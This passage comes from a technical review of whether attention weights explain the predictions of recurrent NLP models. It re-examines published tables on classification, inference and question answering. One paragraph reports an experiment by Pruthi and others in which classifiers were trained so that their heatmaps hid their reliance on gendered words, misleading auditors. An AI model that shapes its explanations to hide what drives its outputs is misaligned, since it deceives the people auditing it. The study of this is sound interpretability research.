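Vashishth and colleagues retrained classifiers with uniform attention weights, and also changed the attention weights of already trained classifiers to test whether the models use the attention they learned. They tested the basic architecture and a hierarchical one, which uses attention to combine words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector. The table shows accuracy with learned attention and the change in percentage points under each alteration.

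| Model and dataset | Learned | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, inference only | Permuted, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Basic, IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Basic, AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Basic, Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Hierarchical, SST | 83.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Hierarchical, IMDB | 89.7 | +0.2 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
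| Hierarchical, AG News | 96.1 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Hierarchical, Yelp | 65.8 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −10.7 |

On IMDB and Yelp, the models used learned attention but barely needed it. The last two columns show losses of 5 to 11 points, compared with less than 1 point after retraining. The larger losses are the relevant ones for interpreting a finished classifier's heatmaps. Part of these losses may come from the output layer receiving unfamiliar averages, but that too means the finished model depends on the weights it learned.

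The model did not need attention on AG News and made little use of it, which supports the decision to drop the dataset. The accuracy losses on SST are also small throughout. The learned model's accuracy on SST has a reported spread of 0.5 points, so the difference between −1.0 and −0.8 is too small to interpret.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that altering attention has little effect on text classification. The effect is small compared with that on their pair-sequence and translation models, but shuffling attention lowered the basic IMDB model's accuracy from 90.7% to 85.6%, so it made about 55% more mistakes. This result is still compatible with the small median changes in output that Jain and Wallace reported. Accuracy falls even if shuffling reverses the decision on only a minority of reviews, or in only a minority of shuffles, and a plot of medians may not show either.

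The comparison with other tasks also contains an error. The paper reports that retraining with uniform attention lowers performance by a relative average of 0.1% on single-sequence tasks and about 50% on the others. Dividing each change in the table by the starting accuracy gives an average of about 0.6% for single-sequence tasks. The gap between the kinds of task is still very large, but the reported figure understates the fall on single-sequence tasks by a factor of about six.

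On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights did less damage than making them uniform, which is unexpected because shuffling puts a large weight on an arbitrary word. This may be because a recurrent encoder gives many positions a vector that already reflects the review's overall sentiment. Shuffled weights would then usually pick out one or two of these vectors, which resemble the input the output layer was trained on, while a uniform average would also include all the neutral ones.

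The largest losses occurred on Yelp, where the base accuracy is only 66.7%. Mohankumar and colleagues reached 95.6% on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, so the lower figure probably comes from predicting star ratings. If so, the number of labels matters as well as the type of task. Almost any approving sentence is enough to classify a review as positive, but distinguishing four stars from five may depend on a few particular words.

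### Is attention with a fixed query only a gate?

A gate in a neural network multiplies each part of a signal by a number between 0 and 1, letting more or less of it through. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in single-sequence tasks is nothing more than this, and that its weights are uninformative for that reason. They begin with a kind of gated layer already known from language models:

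$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

A gating unit computes $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, where $X$ contains the inputs, $f$ transforms them, $g$ scores them, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If $f$ leaves the inputs unchanged, $g$ is the additive attention score with its fixed query, and softmax replaces $\sigma$, the result is the set of weighted position vectors that the attention layer adds up. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* concludes that the weights in single-sequence tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. It argues that the reduction to gating fails in the other tasks because their scores also depend on a second text or on the state of the decoder.

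Replacing $\sigma$ with softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions. A sigmoid gate always gives a position with a score of 2 a weight of 0.88. Softmax gives the same position 0.79 beside two positions with scores of 0, and 0.07 beside 99 of them. A sigmoid gate can also be nearly closed at every position, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. But both rank the positions within a text in the same order, because softmax divides by the same total at every position. Attention with a fixed query is therefore a gate followed by a rescaling of the whole text, and to that extent the proposition is right.

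However, the gating argument does not separate single-sequence tasks from the others. A gate can depend on two inputs, as the gates in an LSTM depend on the current word and the previous state. In natural language inference, the query is a constant vector once the hypothesis is given, so the weights on the premise follow the same formula as the weights on a film review. If being a gate made weights uninformative, the weights in inference models would be uninformative too.

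A gate can still be faithful, ranking positions by their effect on the output as well as any other measure does. In a two-label model with a linear output layer, erasing a position with a weight of 0.01 changes the logit by only 0.05, even if its token score differs from the logit by 5. A very small weight therefore guarantees that the position has a small effect, unless its token score is extreme, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. Readers of heatmaps usually look at the words with large weights, but small weights are a more reliable guide, at least to the effects of the position vectors if not to those of the words at those positions.

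Experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues are direct evidence against gating as the cause of the negative results. They kept the same query-free classifier but added a training penalty for position vectors that point in similar directions. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each position vector and the mean of all the position vectors in the text, which equals 1 when they all point the same way. On IMDB, the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 in the ordinary LSTM to 0.08, the same as for random vectors, and reduced accuracy only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights of the penalised models changed their outputs significantly. Attention was as much a gate in these models as in the ordinary one, so something else must make the ordinary model insensitive to shuffling, most likely the similarity of its position vectors.

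Madsen and colleagues tested faithfulness itself, applying Recursive ROAR to the same recurrent architecture and datasets as Jain and Wallace. To summarise the result as a score, they plot performance against the share of words masked and measure the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the ranking being tested. They divide this by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. A score of 0% means the ranking is no better than random, and 100% means performance drops to the fully masked level as soon as masking begins.

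| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value, and integrated gradients average the gradient over 50 steps between a blank input and the real one. Attention scores highest of the four methods on the diabetes notes and close to the highest on IMDB. On SST, two of the gradient methods are clearly better. The 95% confidence interval for attention is above zero on all four datasets, though only just on anemia (0.8 to 15.5). Attention with a fixed query can therefore be faithful, but how faithful it is varies greatly between datasets.

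The scores also show that how much a model needs attention can be a poor guide to how faithful its attention weights are. On anemia, retraining with uniform weights removed a quarter of the model's margin over a trivial program, yet the attention ranking did little better than random masking. On IMDB, the model hardly needed its attention, but the ranking was moderately faithful.

These scores have two weaknesses. The method retrains the model at every step, so it evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model. Masking can also reveal the label. If a measure marks "bad" as important only in negative reviews, the word is masked only there, and its presence then signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues note that this can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more. It probably affects gradient methods most, since they use the correct label and attention weights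 don't, so the comparison may slightly overstate the relative faithfulness of attention.

### What readers made of the heatmaps

Vashishth and colleagues also had annotators judge heatmaps from their IMDB classifier. They mixed 100 reviews showing the original attention weights with 100 showing shuffled weights, and asked whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The annotators agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

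With the original weights, the model classified 91% of the reviews correctly, and the annotators found the top words relevant in 84% of cases. With shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% correctly, but the annotators found the top words relevant in only 12% of cases. In 74.5% of the shuffled cases, the prediction was correct although the top words were irrelevant. The paper takes this as evidence that attention weights in single-sequence tasks don't provide a reason for the prediction.

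This goes further than the experiment allows. The shuffled half confirms that most IMDB decisions stay the same after shuffling, which the accuracy figures had already shown. The drop from 91% to 84% also fits those figures, though with 100 reviews in each group it could be chance. The original half shows that readers usually find the learned weights plausible. Neither half tests whether the original top words influenced the original prediction. Testing that would have required masking the three words and rerunning the model, with three random words as a control.

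One review in the paper contains the sentences "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The words "great", "too" and "bad" received the most weight. The paper presents this as typical of a gate, because the layer selects words relevant to either sentiment, not just those that support the answer. But a faithful heatmap could look the same. If "bad" lowered the output and "great" raised it, both affected the result and should be dark. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show which way a word pushed the decision. That information is in the position vector and the output layer.

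Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, compute separate attention and polarity scores for each word. The attention score determines the word's weight, and the polarity score indicates how strongly the word points to the positive or negative label. According to the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), Sun and Lu use these scores to explain why predictions can remain stable while the weights differ, and find that how well the two scores match depends strongly on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews could therefore differ considerably in how well their attention heatmaps show which words point to each label.

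Human approval is also easy to manipulate. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others, who trained text classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on these words, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted them, and users wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. The experiment shows that an auditor cannot rule out bias in a classifier by inspecting its attention, even if the highlighted words look sensible, though nothing suggests that ordinary training hides words in this way.

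### Why the negative results came from classification

One reason is that researchers studied classification most. Bibal and colleagues list the tasks and architectures of the work that followed the first two papers of the debate. Of the 22 listed works that report experiments, 15 include text or sentiment classification and only two include translation. Many of the studies also share materials. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the datasets as Jain and Wallace had prepared them, and Madsen and colleagues reused both the datasets and the recurrent model. Results that agree therefore often come from much the same classifiers.

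Jain and Wallace chose to leave tasks like translation for future work. They remark that attention is perhaps most common in such tasks, but that researchers there seldom emphasise interpretability. Their choice is understandable, since a doctor who receives a diagnosis has more reason to ask for an explanation than the reader of a translated sentence. But as a result, most of the experiments on whether attention explains a model used tasks in which attention contributed little.

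Attention contributes little to sentiment classification because the evidence is spread over the whole text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's scores allow a more exact comparison. Their word-by-word network and the recurrent models together give four versions of each classifier: one with neither a recurrent encoder nor learned attention, one with only the encoder, one with only the attention, and one with both.

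| Dataset | Neither | Encoder only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.831 |

On IMDB, a plain average of separately processed words reaches an F1 score of 0.863, 0.039 below the full model. Adding attention improves the score by about 0.02 whether or not the network has an encoder. A long review repeats its verdict in many words, so averaging them all works nearly as well as selecting the best ones. Another review from the IMDB evaluation calls a film "terrible", the acting "lame" and the writing "so bad". A model can miss any one of these words and still classify the review correctly, as it did when its attention weights were shuffled.

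On diabetes, the plain average scores 0.404, not far above the 0.33 of a program that always answers "positive". In a note of 1,858 words, uniform attention gives each word about 0.05% of the weight, so a few decisive words have almost no influence. Attention alone raises the score to 0.699, and a recurrent encoder alone raises it to 0.706. Apparently either can pick out the decisive words, the encoder by spreading their content across the vectors of many positions. Learned attention adds 0.295 without the encoder but only 0.069 with it, so comparing it with uniform attention only in models that have a recurrent encoder greatly understates how useful attention can be for this task. These are single scores without error ranges, so the small differences on SST are weak evidence, but the contrast between IMDB and diabetes is far too large to be noise.

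When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the word-by-word network the LSTM's frozen attention weights, it scored even higher, reaching 0.753 on diabetes and 0.905 on IMDB, as good as the full recurrent model. The weights of these classifiers therefore contain useful information about individual words, even on IMDB, where the LSTM would have performed almost as well without them.

The similarity of the position vectors accounts for much of the insensitivity to shuffling, but it doesn't cleanly separate classification from other tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues measured a conicity for ordinary LSTM vectors of 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.69 on IMDB, but only 0.46 on the anemia notes, which is lower than the 0.56 on SNLI, a pair-sequence task. On the diabetes notes it is 0.61, yet shuffling has a large effect on the positive notes. The rarity of the decisive evidence seems to matter at least as much as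 the average similarity of the vectors.

Attention's failures extend beyond single-text classification. Serrano and Smith found that attention predicted the importance of inputs only noisily in their classifiers, and Jain and Wallace found that it correlated weakly with other measures of importance in classification, question answering and inference. The classification setting can explain why so many of Jain and Wallace's classifiers tolerated shuffled weights. It cannot explain the weak correlation, which also appeared in the other two kinds of task and became much stronger on the same classification datasets when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately.

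## Natural language inference and question answering

Changing the attention weights lowers accuracy far more in natural language inference and question answering than in sentiment or topic classification. Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent models on six pair-sequence datasets, and every change they tested lowered accuracy by at least 26.6 points. Retraining their single-sequence classifiers with uniform weights never lowered it by more than 1 point. They conclude that attention weights reflect a model's reasoning in pair-sequence tasks. However, most of the loss occurs because the second text can reach the output only through the attention weights in their models, so changing all the weights also takes away that text.

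### The losses

Two of the datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, pair premises with hypotheses, and MultiNLI draws on a wider range of texts. The CNN dataset pairs news articles, 761 words long on average, with sentences that are missing a name. Codes such as "@entity13" replace the names, and the model has to choose the code that fills the gap. The bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?". The first task requires one fact from the story, the second requires the model to chain together two facts, and the third requires three.

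The table gives accuracy in percent. The basic model encodes the two texts separately, and the conditional model starts the second encoder from the final state of the first.

| Model and dataset | Learned | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, inference only | Permuted, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Basic, MultiNLI | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| Basic, CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
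| Basic, bAbI 1 | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Basic, bAbI 2 | 95.8 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| Basic, bAbI 3 | 92.8 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Conditional, SNLI | 78.1 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 36.4 |
| Conditional, MultiNLI | 62.4 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Conditional, CNN | 63.6 | 32.8 | 20.5 | 18.7 |
| Conditional, bAbI 1 | 98.6 | 50.9 | 30.8 | 29.8 |
| Conditional, bAbI 2 | 96.2 | 48.3 | 33.4 | 27.9 |
| Conditional, bAbI 3 | 93.2 | 43.4 | 32.3 | 28.0 |

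With learned weights, the conditional model is up to 2.5 points better than the basic one. After retraining with uniform weights, the two are within a point of each other on every dataset. Retraining with random instead of uniform weights changes the scores by at most 1.5 points. Because the two models differ in ability but fall to similar scores, they have probably reached a common limit, likely the accuracy that a model can achieve from one text alone.

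If so, the loss on each dataset is the learned model's accuracy minus that limit. MultiNLI has the smallest loss only because the learned model was already poor at the task. In that case, the sizes of the losses don't measure how well the weights rank the words.

### A premise without its hypothesis

SNLI allows a check on this explanation, because a model retrained with uniform weights must predict the label from the premise alone. Jain and Wallace count 3,219 neutral pairs, 3,237 contradictions and 3,368 entailments in the test set. Always predicting "entailment" would therefore score 34.3%, and the retrained models scored 33.9%.

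A premise-only model is unlikely to beat this program, because premises in the training data probably don't tend to go with particular labels. The counts of the three labels differ by less than 0.4%, as one would expect if annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise. Each premise would then occur equally often with every label, so even a retrained model could not predict the label from the premise alone.

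The learned model's output layer never receives the hypothesis either. To answer "entailment" for one hypothesis and "contradiction" for another, the model must have some premise positions whose vectors lead to the first answer and others whose vectors lead to the second. Attention selects between them. The next table shows how this could work for the premise "A man plays a guitar on stage", with invented numbers and only three positions. The first three columns of numbers are the values a linear output layer would assign to each position for each label.

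| Position | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Weight for "A man holds an instrument" | Weight for "A man is asleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| guitar | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| stage | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 for the first hypothesis and contradiction the same probability for the second. With uniform weights, it gives every label a probability of one third.

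For the second hypothesis, the weight on "stage" is faithful to the position vectors, because erasing that position removes the contradiction. It would still mislead a reader who took it to mean that the word "stage" proves the man is awake. A recurrent encoder can store a signal for "contradiction" at any position, and nothing in training favors the word a person would cite. Real models may store the signal at a more sensible position, but the architecture doesn't require it.

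Random and shuffled weights block information about the hypothesis from the output layer almost as completely as uniform weights do. Shuffling removes the information about which positions received which weights but preserves the sizes of the weights, so the output layer could still distinguish a hypothesis that produces one large weight from one that produces many small ones. This size information might explain why the conditional model scores 36.4% on SNLI after shuffling, about two points above the premise-only limit. None of the alterations in the first table can therefore show whether the learned weights rank the premise words correctly.

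### Which text remained?

The same analysis applies to question answering, once it is clear which text receives the weights. Vashishth and colleagues say the weights fall on the premise in inference and on the question in question answering, where the paragraph supplies the query. They seem to have reversed the question and the paragraph. If the weights fell on the question, the model with uniform weights would use only the question, and "Where is Sandra?" does not indicate a room. That model could hardly have answered 51.7% of the first bAbI task correctly.

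If Sandra is in the garden and Daniel is in the kitchen, a model that reads only the story could name either room and be correct half the time. Sometimes the story alone determines the answer, as in the examples from this task that Jain and Wallace, and Mohankumar and colleagues, print, where both people are in the garden. The CNN result also fits a model that kept the article, because the article shows which codes occur most often, and guessing a frequent one might well succeed a third of the time. The question alone gives little indication of which code is missing.

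Jain and Wallace place the weights on the premise in inference and on the passage in question answering. Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, give the same equations but name the texts differently again, placing the weights on the hypothesis in inference and on the paragraph in question answering. In all these descriptions, only the weighted average goes to the output layer.

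The choice of attended text would considerably affect the results of a test with uniform weights. Annotators who have to write a contradiction may favour words such as "asleep" or "nobody". If the model keeps the hypothesis and loses the premise, it might learn these patterns and score well above one third, even though its attention would be no less faithful. The 33.9% on SNLI suggests that the models in the first table kept the premise. Published descriptions of this model differ even in the names of its inputs, so anyone repeating the test should check the code to see what enters the output layer.

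A further doubt is whether Vashishth and colleagues used the same bAbI stories as Jain and Wallace. With learned attention, Jain and Wallace's recurrent model reached 100% on the first task but only 48% on the second and 62% on the third. The basic model in the first table reached 95.8% on the second and 92.8% on the third. Its version with uniform weights, which apparently never received the question, scored 48.4% on the second, about as well as Jain and Wallace's complete model. Differences in training might explain some of this. But Vashishth and colleagues also write of using one, two and three supporting statements "as the context", which could mean that they shortened the stories, so their bAbI scores are best compared only with each other.

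### What retraining recovers

On the two natural language inference datasets, training the model with uniform attention weights hurts performance about as much as imposing them only at test time. The basic model loses 41.8 points on SNLI in the first case and 42.9 in the second. Retraining recovers almost none of the loss because, although it can teach the output layer to handle unfamiliar averages, it cannot supply the hypothesis.

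On CNN, by contrast, imposing uniform weights on the trained basic model lowers accuracy by 55.9 points, and retraining recovers 25.1 of them. The other 30.8 points remain lost, probably because the model no longer has access to the question. In an average article, uniform attention gives each word about 0.13% of the weight. Without retraining, an output layer trained on vectors dominated by a few positions receives a blend of hundreds. It must choose from 584 possible answers, by Kitada and Iyatomi's count, and gets 7.5% right. With retraining, it can at least learn to make a sensible guess from the blend.

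Retraining the basic model recovers between 13 and 19 points on the bAbI tasks. When the weights change only at inference, the conditional model reaches 20.5% accuracy on CNN, compared with 7.5% for the basic model. This difference cannot be predicted from the route diagram, because the second text still has no path of its own to the output. The conditional model's learned weights may have been less concentrated, which would make a uniform average closer to what the output layer received in training, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm that.

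After shuffling, the basic model scores 8.6% on CNN, which is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that answers in this open-ended task are hard to preserve. Accuracy can also collapse when there are few possible answers. On SNLI, which has only three labels, shuffling reduces accuracy to roughly chance.

### Attention as a pointer to the answer

In bAbI and CNN, the answer is a word in the text that receives the weights, so the attention layer has a clearer function than it has in inference. For the model to answer "garden" and not "kitchen", the context vector has to contain more information about the garden than about the kitchen, and the question can influence that vector only through the weights. Training an accurate model of this kind therefore almost forces the weights to favour a position whose vector contains the answer.

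The human evaluation on bAbI is consistent with this. Vashishth and colleagues followed the same procedure as on IMDB, asking annotators about the three words with the most weight in 100 original and 100 shuffled cases. Agreement between the annotators was again high (kappa = 0.82). The table shows the percentage of cases in each category.

| | Correct, words relevant | Correct, words irrelevant | Wrong, words relevant | Wrong, words irrelevant |
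|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled weights | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

The top-weighted words were relevant in 98.5% of the original cases, and the model was correct in 98%. Shuffling the attention weights reduced both figures to less than a quarter. The first table suggested that accuracy would fall, and relevance should also fall when the weights are in random places.

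In 22% of the shuffled bAbI cases, relevant words happened to receive the most weight, and the model was then correct 43% of the time. When irrelevant words received the most weight, it was correct only 19% of the time. On IMDB the corresponding figures are 79% and 85%, so the model was no more accurate when the top words were relevant. The position of the weight therefore seems to affect the answer on bAbI in a way that readers can recognise. However, the comparison rests on about 22 cases, which is too few to say how strong the connection is.

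Mohankumar and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for ordinary attention on the same kind of story. They asked people to choose between heatmaps from an ordinary LSTM and from an LSTM trained to keep its position vectors different from each other. People preferred the second model's heatmaps in 99% of cases on the first bAbI task, compared with 88.4% on pairs of Quora questions, 72.3% on Yelp reviews and 62.2% on SNLI. The two evaluations don't directly contradict each other, since one measured whether the words were relevant and the other which heatmap was better. But an ordinary recurrent model can retrieve the answer without putting weight on the answer word. If the LSTM reads from left to right, its state at the full stop after "garden" still contains information about the garden, so the output layer could get the answer just as well from weight on the full stop.

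On the Quora questions, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the ordinary LSTM put 23% of its attention on punctuation, which makes up 11.6% of the tokens. A question mark comes at the end of a question, where the encoder's state can summarise everything before it, so that position may be useful to the output layer. Punctuation also received a large share of the attention when the model read only one text, with 34% on Amazon reviews.

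Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights is easier to understand if attention works as a pointer. They let the output change by a total variation distance of up to 0.05 in question answering and 0.01 in classification. For the story in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden, they found alternative weights that changed the output by only 0.003. In a CNN example about a minister who discovered a camera in a shop, the original and alternative weights highlighted different mentions of the code that stood for the minister. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the alternative weights in these examples select a different occurrence of the correct word. They find this unsurprising because a recurrent encoder's state at a word usually reflects that word to a noticeable degree.

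In the garden story, the difference between the two heatmaps matters because Sandra went to only one of the two gardens. A reader who wants to know why the model answered "garden" would object to a heatmap that marked John's garden, but the output layer cannot distinguish the two positions if both contain "garden". These examples are good evidence that different weights can produce the same answer, but weaker evidence that attention has no bearing on the answer, since the alternative weights in both cases still point to it.

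Attention weights can correctly locate an answer and still leave out much of the explanation for it. Suppose a story says that John picks up the ball and then goes to the office, and the question is "Where is the ball?" A model with a single attention layer can match "ball" in the question to "office" in the story only if the encoder has already stored at that position the fact that John is carrying the ball. The weights may then be high on "office" and almost zero on the part where John picks up the ball, even though deleting that part would change the answer. Jain and Wallace report that models without a recurrent encoder did markedly worse on question answering, which suggests that the encoder links much of this information before the attention layer computes any weights.

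### A claim that shuffling changes little

Mohankumar and colleagues appear to contradict the first table. They write that even randomly permuting the attention weights in an LSTM model does not change its output much, which they attribute to the similarity of its position vectors. Their 12 datasets include SNLI, the Quora questions, bAbI and CNN. Their model has the same architecture as the basic model above.

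For SNLI, this claim is hard to reconcile with that architecture. Jain and Wallace's model answered 78% of the pairs correctly. After shuffling, its answer would depend on the premise and hardly at all on the hypothesis, so it could be right for only about 34% of the pairs. On average, then, a shuffle would have to turn right answers into wrong ones for at least 44% of the pairs.

Using a median cannot hide so large an effect either. Suppose a model correctly classifies one premise paired with each of three hypotheses, one for each label. A median change near zero would mean that more than half of the shuffles kept the original label. If the shuffled outputs are much the same for all three hypotheses, at most one label can appear in more than half of them, so the other two hypotheses must show a large median change. In a one-route model with balanced labels, small medians should therefore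 occur in at most about a third of the correctly classified pairs. They could be more common in a task with two unequal labels, because scrambled vectors may lead mostly to the more frequent label.

Similarity between position vectors does not support the claim either. In a sentiment classifier, every vector may encode the sentiment, in which case any weighted average of them gives the right answer. In the one-route inference model, the same premise must produce different answers for different hypotheses, and only the attention weights change. If the premise vectors all had the same effect on the output layer, changing the weights could not change the answer, and the model could do no better than guess. Its accuracy on SNLI is therefore evidence that the vectors differ in ways that affect the output, however similar they are overall.

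The disagreement may arise because the code that Mohankumar and colleagues used gives the second text another path to the output, which their equations leave out, or because their general statement describes their eight classification datasets better than the other four. In either case, the statement is weak evidence against attention in the architecture they describe. Vashishth and colleagues, who report accuracy as well as changes in the output distribution, got the results one would expect from that architecture.

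### Agreement with other measures of importance

Erasing a single position avoids most of the problem with shuffling, because the remaining weights still depend on the second text. Vashishth and colleagues erased the position with the most weight and, separately, a random one, and measured how far each erasure moved the output distribution. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TVD, is zero when two distributions are identical. In single-sequence tasks, the two erasures had similar effects even when the two positions had very different weights. In pair-sequence tasks, erasing the top position usually changed the output substantially more than erasing the random one.

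This is the best evidence in their study that the weights are faithful in pair-sequence tasks, at least to the position vectors. It covers only the top position and does not show whether the second and third are in the right order. The architecture also makes a large effect likely. If attention selects an answer by placing most of its weight on one position, as in the invented guitar example, removing that position removes most of the information about the hypothesis that reaches the output layer. The erasure then correctly shows that the position mattered, but not that the word there was the evidence.

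Attention weights look less faithful when compared with gradients or with the effect of deleting words. In Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out comparison, the average rank correlation with attention was between 0.11 and 0.31 on the question-answering tasks (CNN and three bAbI tasks), no better than the 0.30 or so on IMDB. It was about 0.44 on SNLI. Having a second text is therefore probably not enough to make attention weights faithful to the words, since question answering is among the worst cases.

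Kitada and Iyatomi used Pearson correlation to measure the agreement between attention weights and gradients in their standard recurrent model. Pearson correlation depends mainly on the few words with large values, so it is less affected by noise from unimportant words.

| Type of task | Dataset | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sequence | SST | 0.852 |
| Single-sequence | AG News | 0.822 |
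| Single-sequence | IMDB | 0.788 |
| Pair-sequence | SNLI | 0.741 |
| Pair-sequence | CNN | 0.638 |
| Pair-sequence | MultiNLI | 0.517 |

The agreement is lower on all three pair-sequence datasets than on any of the others, the opposite of what Vashishth and colleagues' account predicts. The pair-sequence models were trained on only half the available examples and were fairly inaccurate (56.6% accuracy on MultiNLI), so part of the difference may be due to poor training.

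Gradients are also a doubtful standard for judging attention in one-route models, because they leave out the score route, which is the only place these models compare premise and hypothesis. Jain and Wallace's results offer slight evidence that this omission matters. SNLI was the only dataset on which attention predicted the effect of deleting a word at least as well as the gradient did.

Kitada and Iyatomi's main experiment is also relevant to interpreting a model's sensitivity to its attention weights. During training, they disturbed the attention scores slightly, in the way that would most change the model's output, and trained the model to give the same output anyway. The method needs no labels, so they could also apply it to the other half of the training examples. With their best variant, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1% on SNLI and from 56.3% to 65.1% on CNN. The correlation with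 gradients also rose, from 0.741 to 0.808 on SNLI and from 0.638 to 0.773 on CNN.

This method trains a model's outputs to change less when its attention scores change slightly, yet the attention weights then agree better with another measure of importance. These changes are much smaller than those from shuffling the weights, and the extra examples alone may have improved the agreement. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat a model's sensitivity to altered weights as a measure of their faithfulness.

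### Giving both texts a route to the output

A fair test of attention in a pair-sequence task needs the hypothesis or question to reach the output by a route other than attention. Otherwise, when Vashishth and colleagues contrast single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks, they are comparing a sentiment classifier that keeps its whole input with an inference model that loses half of it.

The simplest second route adds the hypothesis vector to the output layer. With $c$ for the context vector, $h^Q$ for the vector of the hypothesis, and $W_o$ and $U$ for learned matrices, the output becomes

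$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o c + U h^Q)$$

This is not enough for a fair test. With uniform weights, the score of each label is now a contribution from the premise plus a contribution from the hypothesis, and neither depends on the other. Consider the premises "A man plays a guitar" and "A man naps on a sofa" with the hypotheses "A man is awake" and "A man is asleep". Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amounts by which the two premises favour entailment over contradiction, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the amounts for the two hypotheses. A model that is correct on all four pairs must satisfy

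$$a_1 + b_1 > 0, \quad a_2 + b_2 > 0, \quad a_1 + b_2 < 0, \quad a_2 + b_1 < 0$$

The first two conditions require the sum of all four amounts to be positive, but the last two require it to be negative, so no such model exists. A model with learned weights can avoid this limit because $c$ then depends on the hypothesis. A performance loss under uniform attention would still result partly from the architecture, since the two texts would interact only in the attention layer.

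A hidden layer between the two vectors and the output solves this problem:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_o \tanh(W_c\, c + U h^Q)\big)$$

With the tanh, the premise's effect on the output can depend on the hypothesis even when $c$ is a plain average, so both the learned and the uniform versions of this model can compare the texts.

The version with uniform weights needs two baselines, one trained on the premise alone and the other on the hypothesis alone. The premise-only baseline should score about 34% on SNLI. The hypothesis-only baseline may score considerably higher if the hypotheses contain words that give away the label, and in that case a high score under uniform attention would not prove that the model had compared the texts. Only the part of the score above the better baseline is evidence of a comparison.

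Some architectures already give both texts a path to the output. Jain and Wallace excluded what they call "BiAttentive" models, in which the attention weights on each text depend on the other text. These models compute an average of each text, and both averages remain when the weights are uniform. The BERT models that Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned take the two texts as one joined sequence, so the words of both can also reach the output.

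Even when the model has both texts, uniform attention is likely to do more harm in some of these tasks than in others. SNLI premises average 14 words, so each word would get about 7% of the weight, and a plain average could preserve much of the content. In a CNN article, the one or two sentences that answer the question would be lost among more than 700 other words, as the few decisive words were in the diabetes notes. A recurrent encoder could compensate in the diabetes task by spreading information about those words over many positions, because the model always had to detect the same disease. The encoder of a CNN article has no information about which name the question will ask for, so it cannot single out the relevant sentence in advance. Learned attention is therefore likely to be needed on CNN even after the question has its own route, and less so on SNLI.

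## Translation

Learned attention is far harder to replace in translation than in a review classifier, because a translation model generates one word at a time and each word depends on a different part of the source sentence. Even so, many words stay the same when their attention weights change, since the decoder can also use the words it has already generated. Of the three kinds of attention in a translation transformer, only cross-attention depends heavily on learned weights.

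### One vector for a whole sentence

Bahdanau and colleagues trained English–French models with and without attention to measure how much compressing a source sentence into one fixed vector lowers translation quality. They trained each type of model once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The table gives the models' BLEU scores.

| Longest training sentence | Without attention | With attention | Difference |
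|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 | 7.57 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 | 8.93 |

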